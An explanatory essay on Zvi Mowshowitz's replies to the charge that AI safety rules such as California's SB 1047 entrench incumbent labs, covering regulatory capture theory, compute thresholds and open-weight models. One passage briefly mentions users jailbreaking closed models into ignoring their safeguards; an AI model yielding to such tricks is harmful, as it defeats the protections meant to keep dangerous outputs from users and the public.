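# Zvi Mowshowitz on the charge that AI safety rules protect incumbents

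## What is the "pulling up the ladder" charge, and who makes it?

In debates over AI regulation, "pulling up the ladder" is the accusation that leading AI companies ask for safety rules to keep rivals out, like someone who climbs a ladder and then pulls it up behind them. Investors, free-market writers and senior figures in the second Trump administration have made the accusation, mostly against the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Economists call the underlying worry regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry influences the rules or the regulator to serve itself rather than the public.

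Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional trader, game designer and startup founder, has answered the accusation many times in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. The newsletter now consists mostly of long weekly updates on AI, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. Mowshowitz usually opposes regulation outside AI. He founded Balsa Research, a nonprofit that campaigns against the Jones Act, the 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for American-built ships. Given that record, he can't easily dismiss the idea that established firms use rules to shut out competitors, so he has to explain why AI safety rules are different.

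*On Not Pulling The Ladder Up Behind You* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses how people who run communities and projects can leave a way up for their successors. A meetup organiser, not Mowshowitz, wrote it, and it has no bearing on the charge that AI safety rules protect incumbents.

### The chain of claims

Spelled out, the charge has four steps:

1. A company reaches the top of its market and becomes an incumbent.
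2. It asks the government for rules.
3. The rules cost newcomers more, relative to their means, than they cost the incumbent.
4. Fewer newcomers enter or survive, and competition falls.

Most people who make the charge also claim that the company asks for rules because it wants step 4. That is a separate claim, because a company can sincerely ask for a rule that happens to crush its rivals, or ask for a rule in order to crush them and fail.

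Another version of the charge is that sincere advocates help incumbents get rules that benefit them. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups who favoured bans on Sunday liquor sales, Baptists from conviction and bootleggers because the bans were good for business. The think tank R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. On this account, Mowshowitz's good faith doesn't answer the charge, because incumbents need sincere advocates like him.

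The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is plausible because complying with regulation involves substantial fixed costs. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out that large companies can more easily afford these costs. Suppose a law obliges every developer to spend $5 million a year on testing and paperwork. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 25% for a startup with $20 million. Such a cost is a barrier to entry, and if it lasts it becomes a moat, an advantage that protects incumbents from competition. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, warns that lawmakers who hurry to regulate technology may "convert public fears into private moats", and that the risk is higher in fast-moving industries because companies know so much more than their regulators.

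Rules that do good on balance can still have this effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. In the United States, drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost drove many smaller banks out of business. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how governments might approve advanced AI models before release, records the same worry that approval rules may concentrate development in large organisations.

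### What "capture" means

The standard reference is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for the industry's benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but hardly anyone now discusses capture without citing him.

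Stigler argued that an industry with political power would want control over entry rather than cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it, while a limit on entry leaves the gain with the firms already there. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal body that then controlled airline routes, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

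His closest parallel to the AI dispute concerns trucks. In the early 1930s, as trucks began to take freight from the railroads, Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. The wording of the rule shows that it was meant to protect the railroads rather than the roads. A truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, but only a truck that ran between stations competed with the trains.

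Stigler's statistics are weaker evidence. Across the 48 states, he found looser truck weight limits where railroads hauled freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese cite a rival explanation from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, which is that states with long hauls may have fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. Legislatures could therefore have produced the same pattern by serving the public rather than the railroads.

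Stigler, whom some opponents of AI laws cite, also expected politics to favour small firms in some ways. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. He called this kind of advantage for small firms characteristic of public controls in industries with many firms.

*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to a 2014 book on regulatory capture, distinguishes two kinds of capture. Incumbents seek strict rules that exclude rivals in entry-barrier capture, while in corrosive capture an industry gets rules weakened or removed to cut its costs. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is probably much more common now, because so much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment, and companies mostly want less of it.

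The limited evidence on AI leans the same way. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* and found that they worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of the 17 named agenda-setting as a channel of influence. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, examined 100 articles about AI policy and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. Neither method can show how often companies changed a law. The "ladder" charge also concerns only capture that creates barriers to entry, so evidence that AI companies lobby hard doesn't support it if they lobby for weaker rules.

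Moss and Carpenter classify capture by how much harm it does. Let *B* be the benefits of a rule, *K* its costs and *C* the further loss due to capture. The rule is worth having if *B* − *K* reaches some cutoff *η*. Capture is "strong" if it puts the rule below the cutoff, so that *B* − *K* − *C* < *η*, and "weak" if the rule still meets it. Strong capture is a reason to scrap or rebuild the rule, and weak capture is a reason to repair it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. By this test, an AI safety law could benefit OpenAI or Anthropic and still deserve to pass. An opponent has to argue that *C* is large enough to put the law below the cutoff, not just that it is above zero.

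In a ProMarket article for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's paper, Carpenter objects to treating a benefit to big firms as proof that those firms designed the rule. Even a neutral regulator may trust older companies more and decide faster in their favour, because it has more data on them. He also notes that incumbents often fight rules that would help them. The drug companies that stood to gain most from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 opposed both "tooth and nail".

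### From Altman to Anthropic

The first prominent target of the charge in AI was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In May 2023 he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee and proposed, in the words of the New York Times, "an agency that issues licenses for the development of large-scale A.I. models", along with safety rules and tests that a model must pass before release. Licensing is about as direct a barrier to entry as a government can create, because a developer can't train or release a model without the government's permission.

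Samuel Crombie, a former product manager at Microsoft AI, and Jack Nicastro of the Foundation for Economic Education argued at Econlib that regulatory capture would make entry "virtually impossible". Entry was already difficult, they said, because training took tens of thousands of chips at about $40,000 each. They have a decent case about the effect of licensing. Their account of Altman's motive is weaker, because they infer it from OpenAI seeking profit and standing to gain from fewer rivals, which is the inference Carpenter warns against.

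By February 2025 the argument had reached the White House. Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that excessive regulation might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that he also suggested AI companies asking for regulation might simply be trying to crush their future competitors.

That October, the accusation focused on one company, Anthropic. Jack Clark, a cofounder and its head of policy, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI czar, replied that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios' *New AI battle* traces the quarrel to a fight over state laws. The White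 House had backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Anthropic called this "too blunt" and, after it failed, endorsed a major AI bill in California, SB 53. The bill required more transparency from leading AI labs, and Anthropic was the only major lab to support it, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

That last fact is weak evidence against a simple capture story. If SB 53 protected incumbents, we would expect the other incumbents to have supported it sooner. But the drug companies Carpenter describes also fought laws that would have helped them, and one incumbent may support a law because it hopes for an edge over the rest.

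Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered within days, complaining of "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies. He said he strongly agreed with Vance that government should maximise helpful uses of AI and minimise harmful ones. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Hoffman defended Anthropic's character but did not address what the rules would cost a startup.

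The next year, Anthropic's Mythos model proved so good at finding ways to break into software that officials came to see it as a national security risk. The administration began to discuss government review of new models before release, an idea its own people had mocked. Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the government early access to their models. The policy's new supporters in the administration had no AI company's market share to protect.

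In August 2026, after leaving the czar's job, Sacks said again on the podcast "All In" that Anthropic's strategy was regulatory capture. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, describes the claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and so eliminates startups and open-source models as competitors.

This time Amodei addressed the substance, writing on X that whether regulation entrenches big companies depends on what is in it. He said Anthropic had tried to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". Many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies below a certain revenue or training spend, or applied only to the most advanced models. He granted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the computing power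 it needs.

His answer addresses step 3, and anyone can check it against the text of a bill. Sacks's rejoinder did not address that step. He said that a regulatory agency, "a DMV for AI", would create long queues of models waiting for approval and would handicap the United States against China. That may be a good objection to an agency, but a queue would delay Anthropic's models along with everyone else's, so it is not by itself a reason to think Anthropic would gain.

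Kahn concedes that restaurant chains probably comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison makes regulation look a little better than it should, because opening a restaurant doesn't require a warehouse full of computer chips, as developing advanced AI does.

### Compute thresholds and open weights

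The exemptions that Amodei describes need some way to tell a large model from a small one. Lawmakers often use a compute threshold, an amount of computation in training above which legal duties begin. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes about

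6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, about sixteen times as much. Only a developer who can pay for a very large training run would reach that threshold, so in principle the rule applies to incumbents and not to the startup in the earlier example.

The threshold is fixed, but the compute used to train models keeps growing. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI, whom *Certified Safe* cites, estimated in May 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four to five times a year. At that rate, the leading developers' training compute grows sixteenfold in about two years. Smaller companies follow some way behind as chips get cheaper, so they will eventually reach the threshold if nobody raises it.

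Open-weight models raise a separate problem. Anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights) of such a model, run it on their own machines and modify it, whereas a company that keeps its weights closed sells access through its own servers. A small firm can save a lot of money by building on an open model that somebody else paid to train. But the original developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. If a law makes developers responsible for what others do with their models, or requires them to be able to shut a model down, a closed developer may be able to comply, but an open one may have to stop releasing weights. Startups could then lose the models they build on even though the law explicitly exempts them.

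Amodei said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. He added that open models only partly relieve the concentration of power, since they also need computing power to train and run. He did not say what such rules would look like. Mowshowitz had faced that question two years earlier, when he defended a specific bill, California's SB 1047.

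## Would the rules he defended have shut out smaller developers?

SB 1047 would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and the legislature passed it in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, convened a group of experts to help California develop "workable guardrails". Because the bill never took effect, its impact on small companies can only be estimated from its text and some calculations. The text changed substantially between spring and August, and some objections are true of only one version.

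### Who owed what

Mowshowitz, in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, a magazine article of May 2024, explained how the bill worked at that point. It covered a model if training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or if the developer could expect the model to match what that much computation would have produced in 2024. On his reading, a developer could be in one of four positions:

1. A developer whose model met neither test owed nothing, not even a form.
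2. A developer who modified somebody else's model also owed nothing. The duties for a derivative model stayed with the company that had trained the original.
3. The developer of a covered model could claim a "limited duty exemption" and skip most of the requirements. It had to show either that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, or that it was no more capable than an existing model that was exempt or that was uncovered and lacked such capabilities.
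4. Any other developer of a covered model had the full set of duties.

Those duties began during training, when the developer had to protect the model from hackers, be able to shut it down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write a safety protocol that included tests for hazardous capabilities. After release, it had to maintain reasonable safeguards, re-evaluate its procedures and file a yearly report. A capability was hazardous if it could enable mass-casualty weapons, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes the model carried out autonomously, or comparably severe harm. Developers wrote their own plans and did not need the state's permission to release a model, so the rules were not a licensing system.

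The exemption matters for the "ladder" charge because it helped companies that were behind. If OpenAI showed that a model was safe, a rival that later built one no more capable could rely on that result. The rival would mostly have to file a certificate instead of repeating the expensive safety work. This only helps if some company can get the first exemption, though, and Mowshowitz conceded that perhaps nobody could do so in good faith for models at the level of GPT-5.

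### What the final text changed

Two rounds of amendments, one by June and one in August, rewrote the bill's scope.

| | Spring 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million of computing |
| Modified model | Original developer responsible, however much training the modifier adds | Modifier responsible above $10 million and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning |
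| Company behind the leaders | Could claim the limited duty exemption | No exemption |
| Legal standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| New state body | Frontier Model Division | Nine-member board that sets audit rules and issues optional guidance |

According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a company could ignore the law, apart from some whistleblower protections, if it had not trained a $100 million model, spent $10 million fine-tuning (further training) an existing one, or rented out a very large computing cluster. A company above any of these thresholds had to publish its safety plan (with redactions) and its test results, and pay for a yearly outside audit. Fines of 10% of the cost of training, or 30% for later violations, applied only after harm had occurred or when it was imminent. State officials could adjust the computing thresholds, measured in FLOP, from 2027,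 but only a new law could lower the dollar thresholds.

Mowshowitz regretted the change that helped small developers most. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he wrote that the "AND" before the $100 million made his "heart sink", because as computing gets cheaper, developers could train ever stronger models for the same money without falling under the rules. He accepted that the new wording made clear that the bill applied only to a handful of big companies.

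The final text was harsher on one kind of challenger. *Thoughts on SB 1047* criticizes the removal of the limited duty exemption, arguing that it raised the bill's costs without improving safety. A company that spent $150 million on a model somewhat worse than the best might have claimed the exemption in spring, but by August it would have had the same duties as OpenAI. Few companies fit that description, but they are the ones most likely to compete with the incumbents.

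### Three objections about cost and entry

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the "similar performance" clause. As Mowshowitz reports the argument, the clause existed so that a smaller model that performed as well as the big companies' models would not have lower compliance costs. The Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* makes much the same complaint, calling the standard "vague and expansive".

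Mowshowitz answered that the clause's purpose was safety. Lawmakers were worried about advanced capabilities, and 10²⁶ FLOP was the best available proxy for them, so a model with the same capabilities that was trained with less computation belonged under the same rules. This answers Chilson's claim about the clause's purpose, but not about its effect. As methods improve, a small company could match the best performance of 2024 with much less computation, and the clause would then have covered it. Mowshowitz wrote that by 2027 the clause might apply to many more companies, but that he still wouldn't call it too broad, because using less computation doesn't change what a model can do.

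He also conceded that regulatory requirements can "of course" contribute to moats, and that this bill might do so "to a non-trivial degree" among companies training frontier models. He expected the effect to be modest because compliance would cost a small fraction of what the computing cost.

By June the clause was gone, and Chilson signed a joint letter making nearly the opposite complaint. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) objects that a company whose model passed the $100 million threshold would face regulation "in perpetuity", while a competitor could train a model six months later, at lower prices, and face none. That may be a silly way to regulate, but it would favour latecomers over incumbents.

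Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI lab Answer.AI, made the more familiar argument about cost in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). He warned that fees, audits and lawyers could keep startups out and "concentrate power within established corporations". He added that if developers are liable for misuse of a general-purpose tool, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will dare to make one.

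Mowshowitz replied that a rule can be a barrier to entry only for companies it applies to. He was happy to waive the fees for small businesses. He pointed out that the bill did not hold developers liable for every misuse, and that a good-faith attempt at reasonable precautions was a complete defence. He thought the bill might make entry easier, since newcomers could copy the safety protocols that larger companies published. He wasn't sure of the net effect but expected it to be small. His reply seems right about direct costs to a company like Howard's, but it doesn't address what happens to such a company if the open models it builds on stop appearing.

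The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most detailed case for startups in a letter to Wiener of 2 August. The firm manages investments in nearly 100 AI developers, so it had a stake in the outcome and some knowledge of their finances. It argued that even early-stage startups routinely have training costs above $100 million, citing several that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill counted only the cost of computing for one model, and a startup that raises $150 million will usually spend it on several models and on salaries.

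The fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP applied to computation spent on fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The letter also warned that this threshold would soon catch many startups, because at least three existing models already exceeded it. But the figures for those models (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4) are for training them from scratch.

Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger argument when it said that the bill set no dollar threshold for fine-tuning. The August amendments added one of $10 million. They also removed the perjury penalty, which the firm had said would force startups to hire expensive outside lawyers while big companies used their own. Mowshowitz could then reply that the bill "literally applies to Big Tech and not to Little Tech", and that Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it.

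In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Anjney Midha (2024), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, did not think the $100 million threshold helped smaller developers. He called the bill a "regressive tax" and "blatant regulatory capture", and asked whether the $100 million included researchers' salaries and the purchase of data. The amended bill counted only the cost of computing, at average market prices for cloud services, so salaries and data were excluded.

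### One cost, three training runs

The "regressive tax" label would fit a law with no threshold. Suppose compliance costs every developer $500,000 a year, however large its model. (A lightly traded prediction market of Mowshowitz's gave an 81% chance that an audit would be available for less.) The table shows one year's compliance cost as a share of the training run's cost, treating the $100 million run as just over the threshold.

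| Cost of training run | Share with no threshold | Share with a $100 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 10% | 0% |
| $100 million | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The threshold exempts the small developer from compliance costs, which would otherwise take twenty times the share of its training cost that the $100 million developer pays. If compliance costs *F* and the threshold is *T*, no covered developer pays more than *F*/*T* of its training cost, which is 0.5% in this example.

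That supports Mowshowitz's claim that compliance costs are "trivial" compared with the cost of computing, though his figures are slightly generous to his case. He thought audits were highly unlikely to cost more than 1% of training, because a model is replaced within a few years. Three audits at $500,000 each would cost 1.5% of a $100 million training run. He expected audits to be cheaper than that, and an extra 1.5% would hardly stop a developer that can raise $100 million.

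Among companies above the threshold, larger ones still have an advantage. The $100 million developer pays ten times the share that the $1 billion developer pays, which fits Mowshowitz's concession about moats among frontier developers. Audits are also a small part of the cost, since he says the real costs are the safety precautions. If security and testing cost $10 million, the share for the $100 million developer goes back up to 10%, compared with 1% for the $1 billion developer.

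Mowshowitz also replies that the leading companies already do most of what the rules would require. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and it worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous capabilities. Anthropic ran similar tests. But this makes the comparison with newcomers worse, because a law requiring the tests would cost a company that already pays for them almost nothing extra, while a new rival that would have skipped them would pay the full price. Mowshowitz would say that the rival shouldn't skip them. I think that's reasonable, but it justifies the cost without showing that it is small.

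### Open-weight models

His reply is weakest on open-weight models. Some critics said the shutdown duty would ban them outright. Mowshowitz denied this, and he was right, because in the final text the duty covered only copies the developer controlled. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that Wiener pointed to amendments limiting key requirements to models "controlled by the developer".

The duty to prevent catastrophic misuse is a harder problem, because an open developer loses control of its model on release. Mowshowitz advised assuming that a malicious user will start by stripping out the safeguards, so an open developer has to make sure that the weights themselves are safe even when malicious users have them. Under the final text, the developer also remained responsible for modified versions until someone else had spent $10 million on fine-tuning.

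Mowshowitz accepted that holding open developers responsible might in future put a de facto cap on the capabilities of open-weight models, at some unknown level above GPT-4. He wrote that the cap might not apply to closed models with protections that open ones can't use. That would give an advantage to closed developers, which in 2024 included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The coalition letter from the International Center for Law & Economics describes the same prospect as a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today’s frontier".

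Meta, a large company, would lose most directly, but startups that build on its models would lose too. Mozilla and the AI groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face told Wiener that open models reduce barriers for such startups. Mowshowitz acknowledged the risk to them and said he would accept it. If the bill hampers open models more than closed ones, he argued, it does so "exactly because and to the extent that open models are differentially dangerous".

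So he accepts the effect on competition here but says that safety justifies it. In Moss and Carpenter's terms, he accepts that *C* is above zero and believes that *B* is much larger. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous a freely downloadable frontier model would be, and the charge of regulatory capture is not evidence on that question.

The advantage to closed developers is smaller than it first looks, for two reasons. First, users can also "jailbreak" closed models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards, and Mowshowitz conceded in 2024 that nobody knew how to prevent it. He thought a sufficiently dangerous closed model might also be impossible to release. Second, the final text excused harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. But "elsewhere" did not include other covered models, so Meta could not have defended a release by showing that OpenAI's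 model already gave out the same information.

### Did small developers stay outside the rules?

In May 2024 Mowshowitz predicted that the rules' burdens "will not apply to a small developer for years". He added that anyone who did build a GPT-5-level model from scratch could "owe us some reports".

The first model known to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A separate Epoch AI list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Of these, only Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶) have estimates above 10²⁶. Some models have no numerical estimate, so the true count could be a little higher.

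These models might not all have met the dollar threshold. Mowshowitz cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024. At that price, Grok-3 would have cost about $320 million, well over the threshold. Claude Opus 4 would have cost about $105 million, but prices were falling, so it might have fallen below the threshold.

For the first year or so, then, the prediction held. xAI was founded only in 2023, but a company that can spend $320 million on one training run is not small. The open-weight cap would not have applied either, because Llama 3.1, the one open model that Mowshowitz thought might cross the threshold, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well short of it. But a threshold ten times lower, without the dollar test, would have caught two much smaller companies, Mistral and Inflection, by 2024, since the same list has models from both at just over 10²⁵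 FLOP.

The evidence for later years is a projection Epoch AI made in May 2025. It expected about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (with a range of about 10 to 80) and over 200 by the start of 2030. One large developer can release several models a year, so the 30 need not include any from a small firm. The counts also include models that the $100 million test would exclude, and it would exclude more each year as computing gets cheaper.

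The prediction is harder to check against the spring version of the bill, which Mowshowitz was defending at the time. That version also covered any model that performed as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024, however little computation it took, and Epoch AI's counts don't measure performance. A small developer with an efficient method could have been covered while staying far below the compute threshold.

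## When does he treat the charge as an argument, and when as rhetoric?

Mowshowitz answered Chilson, Howard and Andreessen Horowitz at length, but he has used only a sentence or two to dismiss others who made much the same charge. He has never published a rule for deciding which critics deserve a reply. The account below is a reconstruction from his posts between 2023 and 2026, and he might word it differently.

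He treats the charge as an argument when a critic identifies a provision, the burden it would impose and who would bear it. He treats it as rhetoric when the critic would have made it no matter what the rules contained, or when a claim about somebody's motive replaces discussion of whether AI is dangerous.

### Crying wolf

Both responses appear in a post he wrote in November 2023, shortly after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. The order consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies to write reports. Its main requirement for AI developers was to report training runs larger than any company had yet attempted.

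Bindu Reddy, the chief executive of Abacus.AI, called the order "a remarkable regulatory capture exercise" because it would raise costs for anyone running a large data centre. She had named a cost and who would bear it, so Mowshowitz asked how big it was. He read the order as requiring operators to know who their major customers were and where their computers were, and he couldn't see why that would be expensive. Kevin Fisher, another critic, wrote that OpenAI and a few others had drafted the order so that giant corporations would own AI entirely. Mowshowitz replied only that it was odd they had both read the same document.

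Mowshowitz complained that the people crying wolf "will never not cry wolf", and asked what they would say differently if a wolf arrived. He wrote that if someone reacts to every proposal with the same generic reasoning, their reaction "isn't information".

That is true in a precise sense. By Bayes' rule, an objection should change the odds that a rule is harmful by the ratio

P(critic objects | rule is harmful) / P(critic objects | rule is harmless).

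Suppose a rule is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. If a critic objects to 95% of harmful rules and 90% of harmless ones, their objection raises the chance that this rule is harmful from 50% to about 51%. If they object to 80% of harmful rules and 20% of harmless ones, it raises the chance to 80%.

But this only helps us judge how much to trust a critic's verdict. If a predictable critic points to a bad clause, readers can check the clause themselves. The same arithmetic also applies to people who support every AI law, and Mowshowitz isn't one of them. In *AI #138 Part 2*, his newsletter of October 2025, he discussed AB 1064, a California child safety bill that industry groups had lobbied hard against. Its definition of a "companion chatbot" was broad enough to include ChatGPT, and he thought its standard might be impossible to meet. He concluded that the lobbyists seemed to be right,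 although they had an obvious financial interest.

### The slippery slope

Mowshowitz treated one objection to the executive order with more respect, even though it was not about the order's text. Critics said that mild reporting rules would grow into heavy ones. He wrote that this slippery-slope argument "is usually valid" and was the correct reason to worry about the order.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng described two ways it could happen. Computing gets cheaper, so small companies eventually cross a fixed threshold, and governments tend to make reporting requirements more burdensome over time. Mowshowitz himself mentioned the National Environmental Policy Act, an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who says that a rule only requires reports. Since 1970, the law has required federal agencies to write a statement on the environmental effects of major projects. The White House Council on Environmental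 Quality found that the full statements agencies finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years.

A first rule can also make the next one easier to pass. One reader of the order pointed out that it brought terms like "model weights" and "compute thresholds" into official documents, so later lawmakers would not have to start from nothing. Capture may also come after a law passes, so a careful reading that finds the text harmless doesn't rule it out. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, describes capture as a company that can't repeal a law taking control of the people who enforce it.

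In the notation of Moss and Carpenter, a rule as written is worth *B* − *K*. Let *p* be the probability that passing it leads to a much worse rule, and *L* the loss if that happens. Then a critic should oppose even a good rule if

*pL* > *B* − *K*.

If the loss from a rule ratcheting up would be twenty times the rule's benefit, a probability above 5% that this will happen is enough to justify opposing the rule. Mowshowitz accepted this reasoning, writing that nobody has to support a rule that is good as written if they expect it to ratchet up and become bad.

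He replied that if companies still only had to report, complying would be cheap even for those that crossed the threshold later, and an AI model could draft the report. He did not expect the government to add burdens that safety didn't require, though he called that "a possible world". He also said the critics' only alternative was to do nothing indefinitely.

The reply about cost holds up fairly well. The policy analyst Will Rinehart estimated that the Commerce Department's reporting rule might take a business up to 1,140 hours. At $150 an hour, that is up to $171,000, or about 0.24% of the $70 million that Jack Clark thought a 10²⁶ FLOP training run cost in 2024. That is a lot more work than sending an email, but it won't keep out anyone who can pay for the training run.

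Later events bear out only part of the rest. The order did not become stricter, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But the proposals have grown a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now wants federal law to include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and a way to pace the leading developers. Amodei regards these measures as a minimum.

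In 2023, when Reddy wrote of a "compliance regime" for the largest models, Mowshowitz replied that the order required only a report, but that he certainly hoped it would lead to such a regime. He also hoped that within a few years the law would treat capable models as dangerous until proven safe. So critics who saw the order as a first step were right about what at least one of its defenders wanted. Mowshowitz disagrees with them about whether the later steps would be bad, which depends on how dangerous AI is.

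### Sacks and Clark

Mowshowitz had much less patience with Sacks's October 2025 accusation that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He called it a lie and a conspiracy theory. Clark's essay contained no provision that could burden a startup. In it, Clark asked AI developers to tell more people what worries them, listen to the answers and work out a policy from there.

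Sacks made one checkable claim, that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had nothing to do with the origin of the state bills and would oppose the vast majority of them. The only one he could remember Anthropic endorsing outright was SB 53, which Sacks had praised the week before as a possible model for a national law. This is Mowshowitz's best evidence, because Sacks can't easily present support for a bill he likes as a plot against startups.

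He was less convincing on whether state laws hurt startups. He granted that they might if enough bills accumulated in the future, but he dismissed warnings about prominent bills as mostly "fabricated or hallucinated" and gave no figures.

He also broke his own rule when he introduced Sacks's words by accusing him of "an ongoing attempt at regulatory capture", and when he told readers that Andreessen Horowitz and other technology investors were lying to push their agenda. These are claims about motive, and a reader who discounts Sacks's version should discount them too. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* had already questioned the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests.

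Mowshowitz will discuss bias if the critic asks something he can answer. In the same newsletter he gave a long answer to Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who had also questioned the motives of AI safety organisations. Krishnan said it was hard to trust policy work with an ideology behind it, but he put his complaint as questions, such as how many employees of these organisations think the chance of an AI catastrophe is below 10%. Mowshowitz went through the questions one by one and agreed that forecasting and advocacy would benefit from a wider range of views.

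### A letter with no clauses

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Amodei signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Critics quickly called it regulatory capture, among other things, and The AI Daily Brief thought their criticisms had merit.

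In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz endorsed the letter. He wrote that some people cry "international tyranny" at any groundwork for cooperation "no matter its contents", while others attribute all such efforts to profit or delusion. He replied only, "Consider your opinions noted, good sirs. We get letters."

This was too quick. The letter named no threshold, agency or penalty, and Mowshowitz thought it would have been a serious mistake to specify the interventions. Leaving them out may have been good tactics, but it meant critics had no specific clause to cite as costly.

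Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that all the signatories he knew were sincere, and that he suspected the accusations of ulterior motives came partly from fear. He may be right about the signatories he knew, but that doesn't answer the "bootleggers and Baptists" version of the charge, and his explanation of the critics is itself a guess about motive.

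Critics have been more specific when responding to concrete proposals. Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams for such a process, while startups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb". In October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the large companies' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse".

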